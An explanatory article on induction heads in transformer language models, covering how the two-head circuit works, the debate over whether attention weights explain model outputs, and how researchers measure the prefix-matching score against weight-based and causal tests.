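# Induction heads: when reading attention patterns agreed with causal tests

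## Attention patterns and the dispute over what they show

An induction head is a small component that continues repeated text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When token A is followed by B in a passage and A appears again later, the head finds the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described such heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied very small models trained at the AI company Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that a model's predictions improve as it gets more text.

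For any piece of text, an attention head produces a table of numbers, called its attention pattern, that researchers can inspect. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether these patterns explain a model's output. For induction heads, the patterns were a good guide, at least in small models. When researchers removed the heads that had the pattern typical of induction heads, the models lost much of their in-context learning.

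### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The name "Ralph" may be a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph". At every position, the model predicts the next token.

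The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The residual stream at each position is the running total of that vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the arrangement as a set of parallel processing streams, one per position. A small model's stream has hundreds of dimensions, and a large model's can have tens of thousands.

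Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on one position at a time, so attention heads are the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Interpretability researchers mostly prefer to measure effects in logits. The stream is a sum, and the logits are a linear function of it (apart from a rescaling step, layer normalisation), so researchers can calculate how much a single head added to a token's logit. Probabilities do not divide up in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to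 a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### What one attention head computes

To determine where to draw information from, a head at position i computes a query vector from the stream at i and a key vector from the stream at each position j up to and including i. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score for that j, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. A(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the attention pattern is the full table of these weights, with one row for each i. Saying that a head "attends" to a position means only that the weight there is large.

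Next the head determines what to bring. It multiplies the stream at each position j, written x_j, by two matrices in turn, the value matrix and the output matrix. Their product is a single matrix, W_OV. The head then adds up the results according to the weights:

output at i = Σ_j A(i,j) · W_OV · x_j

This output goes into the residual stream at position i. The query and key weights form the head's QK circuit, which sets A. The value and output weights form its OV circuit, which sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two circuits can be cleanly separated. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model that has attention heads but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the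 heads no longer compute where to attend.

The attention pattern alone doesn't show how much each token contributes to the head's output. The formula multiplies A by W_OV x_j, and the table shows only A. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to a later one, and the vectors W_OV x_j for those tokens have lengths 0.1 and 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08, while the later one contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though that token has a quarter of the first token's weight.

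Real models often put large attention weights on tokens that contribute little to a head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Earlier work had reported that BERT's heads put very large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates stretches of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors the heads took from [SEP] were short, and tended to be shorter where the weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights.

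Newer models treat the first token of a text similarly. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, it receives on average 0.708 of the attention. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), its share falls to 0.142 under a measure that also accounts for the size and direction of the vectors that heads take from it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small value vectors at the first token. The usual interpretation is that heads attend to such a token when they have little to contribute. Induction heads do this too, attending to the start of the text and writing almost nothing when the current token has not occurred before.

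One partial remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Elhage and colleagues did when displaying their patterns. This still leaves out the direction of W_OV x_j, which determines which logits rise and which fall. Two heads could have identical patterns while one raises the logit of the token it attends to and the other lowers it. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by two scores, one for where the head attends and one for what it writes.

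After the first layer, x_j no longer represents only the token at position j, because earlier heads have added information from other positions. A large weight on a position therefore does not show that the head is using the token there, and no reweighting fixes this. Induction heads depend on this mixing, since they find their target using information an earlier head stored there about the preceding token.

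### The dispute of 2019

Before the transformer existed, researchers added attention to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a hidden state along. They soon commonly showed the weights as a heatmap over the input and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that practice and found that the weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the second finding rested on an unfair test, and proposed four tests of their own.

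Jain and Wallace worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Their tasks included sentiment, news topics, medical diagnoses and question answering. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the predictions, they should agree with gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) and with leave-one-out scores (how much deleting each word changes the output). They measured agreement with gradients by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

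"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) altered a trained model's attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In some runs, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random. In others, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small margin, 0.01 for the classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01, strongly negative, both times.

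Jain and Wallace's results included exceptions. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network had caused the lower values, because its hidden state at each word already mixes in the other words, so a weight on that state is weak evidence about the word itself. Also, on one medical task, where a few words reliably indicate diabetes, shuffling the weights did change the positive predictions.

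Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores but objected to the substituted weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had separated the two and searched for new weights for each text individually. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces each review to one number. Many weightings will produce the same number, so finding one proves little.

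Their own tests gave mixed results. On a news dataset, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned weights contributed so little there that the dataset could not help settle the dispute. The same researchers also trained new models to match the original predictions using different attention weights. They succeeded, but these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

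The most informative test used the attention weights in a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, that network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights evidently carried information about which words mattered, although on one of the four datasets, which concerned anemia, the weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere did just as well.

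The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which matches what the model did. They agreed that anyone looking for the single faithful explanation should be cautious about relying on attention weights.

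Neither paper examined the heads of a transformer language model. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They pushed every head in every layer towards function words and punctuation, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Predictions in GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model did not change, the larger LLaMA model showed signs of harm, and the gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out. This evidence is weaker than it may look because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, while the null results concern longer ones. More importantly for induction heads, pushing all heads uniformly reveals very little about any one of them, since a model's predictions may depend heavily on where a particular head attends even if they don't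 depend on average attention.

### Three kinds of evidence about a head

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the years since as a move from looking at attention to intervening on heads. Work on induction heads does both, and also examines the model's weights.

Researchers read a head's attention pattern by running the model on some text and looking at the attention weights A. This takes little compute, works on models of any size, and shows where the head attends on that text. It doesn't show W_OV x_j or how the rest of the model uses the head's output.

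Reading the weights means working from the trained matrices without running any text. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attention to each token would change the logit of every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need summary statistics even for a single head. The method works best in models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues found it much harder to apply in large models, and instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

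Intervening means changing something inside the model and measuring what happens to the output. Jain and Wallace's shuffling was an intervention on A alone. Most work on transformer heads replaces the head's whole output, in one of three ways:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Example: zero a head while the model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and see how far the logit of "sat" falls.
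- Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a body of text. Example: on the same sentence, give the head its average output, so that it still adds whatever it adds everywhere but nothing specific to cats and mats.
- Activation patching replaces an internal activation, such as a head's output, with the one from another input. Example: save a head's output on "The Louvre is in", insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and see whether "Paris" gains on "Rome".

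Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later layers may rely on a constant that the head always supplies, and zeroing the head removes it along with everything else. In most situations they prefer patching to both, because researchers can control what changes by choosing the second prompt. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts name different landmarks but share their language and grammar, so patching a head that only detects that the text is English will have no effect.

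The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Inserting activations from an intact prompt into an altered one tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the model needs the intact activations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the altered prompt should still resemble ordinary input, because strange input may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the head under study.

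After 2019 there was good reason to expect attention patterns and interventions to disagree. For induction heads they largely agreed, though Elhage and colleagues called these heads an "object lesson" in how a pattern can both inform and mislead. The pattern shows where the induction head attends but does not show the earlier head that makes this possible. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlations for their largest models. This leaves open why reading the pattern and intervening on the head gave largely the same answer for induction heads, and how far that agreement extends to larger models and other kinds of head.

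## How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues worked out how an induction head interacts with the earlier head it depends on, using a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They examined the heads' behaviour on the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley".

### The circuit on one sequence

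Suppose the model has read "Mr D urs ley saw Mr D urs" and has to predict the next token.

1. At "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "urs". It uses position alone, so it does the same for any pair of tokens.
2. The previous-token head's OV circuit writes the identity of "urs" into the residual stream at "ley". The stream there now holds two facts: the token here is "ley", and the token before it is "urs".
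3. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "urs" and a key from every position so far. The query represents the current token and each key represents the preceding token. The query for "urs" matches the key at "ley", so the head attends to "ley".
4. The induction head's OV circuit reads the other fact at that position, the identity of "ley", and raises the logit of "ley".

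The induction heads behaved the same way with random tokens as with the name Dursley. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence repeated three times, which looks nothing like its training text, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Chan and colleagues later tested this account more rigorously with a method called causal scrubbing.

A head reads the residual stream to compute its queries, its keys and its values, and an earlier head can affect any of these. Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates them with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

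- Q-composition: an earlier component records at "in" that a location should come next, and a later head's query uses this to decide where to attend.
- K-composition: an earlier component records at "Tower" that the token completes a proper noun, and a later head's key uses this to attract attention to it.
- V-composition: an earlier component records at "Tower" that the landmark is in Paris, and a later head moves that information to "in".

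The induction circuit uses K-composition. The previous-token head changes where the induction head attends, and the induction head then copies a token from earlier in the text.

With V-composition, two heads act as one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops. Elhage and colleagues tested whether such pairs mattered in their model by holding all attention patterns fixed and removing every path that ran through two heads. The loss changed little. The test did not measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because the fixed patterns preserved them.

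### The circuit as matrices

Two tables describe what a first-layer head does with tokens. Each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

The QK table is W_E^T W_QK W_E. The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into its vector, and W_QK, the product of the query and key weights, compares two such vectors. Ignoring position, the entry in row "urs" and column "ley" is the attention score from "urs" to an earlier "ley" before softmax.

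The OV table is W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The entry in row "ley" and column "urs" is how much full attention to "urs" would change the logit of "ley". A head that copies has large positive entries on the diagonal, where the row and column tokens are the same.

The OV table describes an induction head's copying well enough, but the QK table misses how it finds its target. By the second layer, the stream at each position contains the token's embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote. The attention score multiplies the stream at one position by W_QK and by the stream at another, so it expands into a sum of terms, one for each way of pairing a part of the first stream with a part of the second. The term that makes an induction head is

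Id ⊗ A^(prev) ⊗ W, where W = W_E^T W_QK W_OV^(prev) W_E

The symbol ⊗ joins operations that act on separate parts of the input. The factors do the following:

- Id is the identity, and it acts on the query side. It moves nothing, so the query uses the token at the current position.
- A^(prev) is the previous-token head's attention pattern, and it acts on the key side. It brings information to each position from the position before.
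- W compares the two tokens that result. Reading its formula from right to left, it embeds the earlier token, passes it through the previous-token head's OV circuit, and compares it with the current token through the induction head's QK weights.

If the previous-token head attends only one position back, the term reduces to a simple lookup:

score(i, j) = W[token at i, token at j − 1]

When W is large on its diagonal and small elsewhere, position j gets a high score exactly when the token before it matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of W to check for matching and those of the OV table to check for copying.

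Some models develop a more elaborate version. Suppose the text also contained "nursery", split into "n", "urs" and "ery". The simple circuit would match "ley" and "ery" equally well. Elhage and colleagues found other two-layer models with a head that attends a bit further back than one token. They suggest this head lets an induction head compare the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate. In this example, "D" would match "D" but not "n", so the induction head would attend more to "ley".

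### A worked example

The following model has a vocabulary of six tokens and invented weights. Its text begins with a special START token, as in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. The previous-token head gives weight 0.8 to the previous position and 0.2 to the current one, because real previous-token heads rarely attend only to the previous position. The matrix W has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. START also gets a score of 5 from every query.

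The table gives the induction head's scores and weights at the second "urs".

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote there | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | START | 5 | 0.047 |
| 1 | Mr | 0.8 START + 0.2 Mr | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | D | 0.8 Mr + 0.2 D | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | urs | 0.8 D + 0.2 urs | 2 | 0.002 |
| 4 | ley | 0.8 urs + 0.2 ley | 8 | 0.947 |
| 5 | saw | 0.8 ley + 0.2 saw | 0 | 0.000 |
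| 6 | Mr | 0.8 saw + 0.2 Mr | 0 | 0.000 |
| 7 | D | 0.8 Mr + 0.2 D | 0 | 0.000 |
| 8 | urs | 0.8 D + 0.2 urs | 2 | 0.002 |

The score at "ley" is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Softmax exponentiates every score, which gives e^8 ≈ 2,981 for "ley", e^5 ≈ 148 for one other token, e^2 ≈ 7.4 for each of two tokens, and e^0 = 1 for each of the remaining five. The total is about 3,149, so "ley" gets 2,981 / 3,149 = 0.947 of the attention.

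Suppose the OV circuit raises the logit of each attended token by 5 times its attention weight and writes nothing for START. The logit of "ley" then rises by 5 × 0.947 = 4.73, and no other logit rises by more than 0.03. If the rest of the model gave all six tokens equal logits, the head would raise the probability of "ley" from 17% to 96%.

Without the previous-token head, every score except START's would be 0. START would get 0.949 of the attention, and the logit of "ley" would rise by only 0.03, even though the induction head itself would be unchanged.

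At the first "urs", nothing earlier matches. The tokens so far are START, "Mr", "D" and "urs", with scores of 5, 0, 0 and 2. START gets 0.94 of the attention, and the largest change to any logit is 0.23. This is the resting behaviour mentioned earlier. The attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. The two rows are about equally concentrated, at 0.94 and 0.95, but the head's effect on the logits is about twenty times larger in the other row.

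Elhage and colleagues also point out that gradients can mislead here. The sensitivity of an attention weight a to its own score is a(1 − a). For "ley" this is 0.947 × 0.053, or about 0.05, and if the match scored 12, the sensitivity would be about 0.001. A gradient-based measure could therefore assign little importance to the first "urs", even though deleting that token would destroy the match. Jain and Wallace had treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention weights, but in a confident induction head, the gradient may be a worse guide than the attention weight.

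### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the stream at "ley" contains only that token and perhaps its position. The attention score from "urs" to "ley" is therefore the same whether the token before "ley" was "urs" or "saw", so a first-layer head cannot single out the token that followed the earlier "urs".

One-layer models learn cruder kinds of copying. Elhage and colleagues showed that their heads implement "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied. Some came close to induction on words that the tokeniser sometimes splits. For example, at "R", they attended back to an earlier " Ralph" (one token, with its space) and raised the logit of "alph". But this depends on a link between "R" and " Ralph" learned in training, whereas an induction head works even for pairs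 that were absent from training.

Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic errors. A head that attends from "in" and from "at" to an earlier "keep" can promote both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because its output depends only on "keep", it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

This rules out a single first-layer head, but a layer has many heads whose outputs add up. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit for the whole layer. In their task, the model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. For a sequence of length n, a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision can do this only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads and dimensions,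 and precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

Sanford and colleagues' proof relies on a game in which Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. Alice may send one message, which must be at least k bits long to guarantee that Bob gets the right bit. To turn the game into an induction task, Alice's bits are placed in a sequence, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that solves the task will output Bob's bit. In a single layer, each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions, and Alice can compute her share of both sums without knowing which bit Bob wants. She sends him those totals, which take roughly h × m × p bits, and he finishes the calculation. h × m × p therefore can't be much smaller than k, because Bob would then get the right bit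 from a message shorter than k bits.

The theorem matters less at practical sizes. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of at most 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer model of that size solving the task. Experiments suggest that training doesn't find such solutions. Olsson and colleagues report no induction heads in one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which two-layer transformers learned the task but one-layer transformers were hard to train on it.

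### Measuring composition from the weights

To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for each pair of heads in different layers. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, it is

‖W_QK^(2) W_OV^(1)‖ / (‖W_QK^(2)‖ × ‖W_OV^(1)‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is high when head 1 writes in directions to which head 2's keys are sensitive. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK^(2) takes its place, and for V-composition, W_OV^(2) does. Elhage and colleagues then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

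Their original figure showed K-composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads, and almost nothing else. They later published a correction. To save time, their code had moved a factor from one end of the matrix product to the other, which leaves the product's trace and nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change its Frobenius norm. The faulty formula happened to produce high values for induction circuits and filter out other kinds of composition.

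In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as prominent as before, so the two-head circuit still holds. But there is more composition overall, whereas the original figure gave the impression that the model contained hardly any beyond this circuit. Two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The composition score has weaknesses even when the code is right. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few directions with large weights can dominate it. They propose a measure that ignores the size of the weights and uses only the overlap between the directions one head writes to and those another reads from. In a two-layer attention-only model, their measure identified the top induction head's links with both leading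 previous-token heads. The composition score identified only one of these links and was relatively high for many other pairs. Both measures use weights alone, so neither can establish how much the model relies on the second link when it runs.

### A second route to the same pattern

An induction head can also find its target by Q-composition, without a previous-token head. This requires a model that adds position embeddings, vectors encoding each token's place in the text, to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this. On the toy sequence, the second route goes as follows:

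1. At the second "urs" (position 8), a duplicate-token head attends to the first "urs" (position 3). It has to match the token while avoiding its own position, where the token is also "urs".
2. The duplicate-token head copies the position embedding for 3 into the stream at position 8.
3. The induction head's query shifts that embedding forward by one, to represent position 4, and matches the key there.
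4. The head attends to "ley" and copies it, as before.

A head can easily compute the shift if position n is encoded as a point on a circle, (sin ωn, cos ωn). Moving from n to n + 1 then rotates the point by the angle ω, which is the same for every n, so a fixed matrix in the QK circuit can do it. According to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, GPT-2's learned embeddings have roughly this structure. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish this work, includes exercises in building both routes by hand. The exercises call the second route "pointer arithmetic", after the programming technique of computing with memory addresses.

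Some models lack the position information this route needs. The models Elhage and colleagues studied used positions only to compute queries and keys, so no head could copy a position embedding from one token to another. Rotary embeddings, a popular alternative, also prevent this copying. Such a model might still compute positions itself and store them in the residual stream, but *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of both routes, reports no known evidence that any model builds induction heads this way.

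Where both routes are possible, it is less clear which one models use. The walkthrough reports that the pointer-arithmetic version seems to form less easily. In his glossary, Nanda writes that models like GPT-2 have more difficulty forming induction heads at all, and guesses that having two routes weakens the training signal for each. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found strong overlap between what some previous-token heads write and what induction heads' keys read. This suggests that at least some of its induction heads use the first route, though it does not exclude the second.

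The induction head's attention pattern cannot show which route the model uses, because in both cases the second "urs" attends to "ley" and the head then raises the same logit. To tell the routes apart, researchers have to examine the weights or intervene on the earlier heads. Removing the previous-token head would disable only the first route, and removing the duplicate-token head would disable only the second.

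## The prefix-matching score: measuring where the head attends

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, from the current token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Some papers call it the induction score. Olsson and colleagues measured it on every saved snapshot of every model, up to 13 billion parameters, but ablated heads only in the small models because ablation took far more computation.

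### The procedure

Olsson and colleagues scored each head as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Repeat the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front.
3. Run the model and record the head's attention pattern.
4. Average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier copies.
5. Do this for 10 examples and average the results.

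Many later papers use only two copies, which makes the formula simpler. Let the start token be at position 0, the first copy at positions 1 to N, and the second at N + 1 to 2N. The token at position i in the second copy also appears at i − N, and the token after that one is at i − N + 1. The score is therefore

score = (1/N) Σ A(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N

Suppose the sequence is "fig oar hex", so N is 3. The table shows an invented attention pattern for the second copy, with the target entries in bold.

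| Attention from | START (0) | fig (1) | oar (2) | hex (3) | fig (4) | oar (5) | hex (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fig (4) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.02 | | |
| oar (5) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| hex (6) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.40** | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60.

The last row is slightly odd because the first "hex" ends the first copy, so the token that followed it is the "fig" that opens the second copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, include this row in their average. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, leave it out and divide by N − 1, which would give 0.70 here. With 50 tokens, the choice changes the score by at most 0.02.

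### Which token is the target?

Olsson and colleagues describe the target tokens confusingly. Their methods text says these tokens "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", and their definition of prefix matching refers to previous tokens that "were followed by" the current one. Taken literally, both phrases pick out the token before the earlier match. At the final "oar" in "fig oar hex fig oar", that would be "fig", but an induction head attends to "hex". An earlier version of the definition correctly referred to tokens "preceded by the current token", but the paper's change log lists that wording as an error that was replaced.

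The rest of the paper leaves little doubt about the intended target. By the same definition, the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. Tom Lieberum looked for induction heads in public models, and Olsson and colleagues published his comment with the paper. He describes a head that attends to the previous B when reading the last A.

Other papers have similar problems. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the score as attention to the earlier A itself. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) first describes the target as the token that comes next, but then describes the calculation as attention to each token's own earlier occurrence. Duplicate-token heads attend to that earlier occurrence, and *HeadMem* (2026) scores this behavior separately. The code behind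 these papers may well be correct, but the choice of target makes a large difference. In the "fig oar hex" example, attention to the earlier occurrence averages 0.04, and attention to the token before it averages 0.06.

### Attention split over several copies

With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences and therefore three targets. If a head gives each target 0.3 of its attention, the row's score could be 0.9 (the sum) or 0.3 (the average).

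Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all the target entries. Each token in the sequence has one target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, for a total of six. But these six entries lie in only three rows, and the attention in each row sums to 1, so even a perfect head would score only 3/6 = 0.5 under a literal average.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) avoids this ceiling by summing the attention within each row before averaging over the rows. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also use four copies and describe an average, but they report scores as high as 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, so they presumably summed within rows too.

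Under either method, the way a head divides its attention among the copies doesn't affect its score. A head that puts all of it on the most recent target scores the same as one that spreads it evenly over three. The two methods also rank heads identically, because one score is always half the other. But a head needs twice as much attention on the targets to reach a threshold of 0.3 under the literal average.

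### Random tokens and the start token

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token without matching a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head that attends from nouns to earlier verbs would attend to "sat". Olsson and colleagues wanted to exclude heads like this, which attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, whether or not those tokens followed the current one earlier in the text. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, no token is particularly likely to follow any other, so a head that consistently attends to the right one is almost certainly using the repetition.

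Olsson and colleagues excluded the most common and the rarest tokens, presumably because the most common include punctuation, which heads often treat in special ways, and because a model has had little chance to learn about the rarest. Crosbie and Shutova drop the most and least common 4%. Yamagiwa and colleagues sample from the first 20,000 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, which are mostly its more common tokens.

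Random tokens also make the test narrow. It finds heads that match literal tokens and attend to the very next one, and it can miss heads that do something closely related:

- *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words. When the next word consists of several tokens, they attend to its last token rather than its first. The paper uses a separate score to find them.
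- Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied heads in Llama3-70B that continue abstract patterns such as ABA with new tokens each time. Across all the model's heads, the prefix-matching score had a correlation of only 0.13 with a causal measure of this behaviour.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing like induction. A high score also leaves it uncertain whether the head matches one preceding token or several, because both kinds of head attend to the same place on a repeated random sequence. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match several.

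The start token serves a different purpose. It gives a head somewhere to attend when there is nothing to copy, as in the previous section's worked example. Olsson and colleagues report that without this token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got "anomalously low scores" on the test sequences. They included it when measuring prefix matching but forgot to include it when testing for copying. The scores were probably low because the heads had to attend to an ordinary first token instead, which is unusual input for a model trained with a start token.

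Among later papers, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) and *HeadMem* start the sequence with a special token, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a sequence without one. If the token is missing, a high score is still informative, but a low score may only reflect the token's absence.

### Checking the score against the weights

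Attention on random tokens could in principle come from some mechanism other than the two-head circuit. Olsson and colleagues therefore compared the score with a measure that they calculated from the trained weights. It uses the matrix W from the previous section, which compares the current token with the token before each candidate position. For a given head, they did the following:

1. Measure how much each head in earlier layers behaves like a previous-token head, by averaging its attention from each position to the one before on an example text.
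2. Compute W for the given head paired with each of those earlier heads.
3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the result of step 1.
4. Take the trace of the total, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues.

A large positive trace means the head tends to attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. In the six-token example from the previous section, each diagonal entry of W is 10, so its trace is 60. The one earlier head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous position, so the weighted trace is 0.8 × 60 = 48.

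In the real models, W has 65,536 rows and columns, one for each token in the vocabulary. But the reordering of factors that caused the error in Elhage and colleagues' composition scores does not change a trace, so a 768 × 768 matrix gives the same trace.

The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score in the small attention-only models. This correlation is useful because the two measures are computed so differently, the score by running the model on random tokens and the trace mostly by multiplying weights. It also helps with the problem of wording, because the trace concerns attention to the token after a match and would be surprising as a match for the score if Olsson and colleagues had measured attention to the token before.

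The trace covers only K-composition with previous-token heads and is undefined for heads in the first layer. It adds up entries for the whole vocabulary, so a few large ones can dominate. It also depends on the overall size of the weights. When Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay (a training setting that shrinks weights) after about 5 billion tokens, the trace curves bent visibly, although they considered this unrelated to the formation of induction heads. The attention score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across models.

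### Later variants and the chance level

Researchers have since used sequences of 50 to 1,000 tokens and averaged over 4 (Yang and colleagues) to 1,000 (Yin and Steinhardt) random draws. Sequence length mainly affects the chance level, which is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over every available position.

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) shows models the same 128 random tokens twice. It gives the chance level as 1/128, or about 0.008, and reports that an untrained model scores about 0.006. A head that spread its attention evenly would score slightly below 1/128, because each token in the second copy can attend to between 129 and 256 positions. Its average score would be about 0.69/N, where N is the number of tokens in one copy. For 128 tokens that is about 0.005, close to the untrained model's score.

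The table gives the corresponding values for several studies. For those with four copies, it assumes that attention is summed within each row.

| Study | Tokens in the sequence | Copies | Score under even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 0.031 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 0.007 |
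| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 | 2 | 0.005 |
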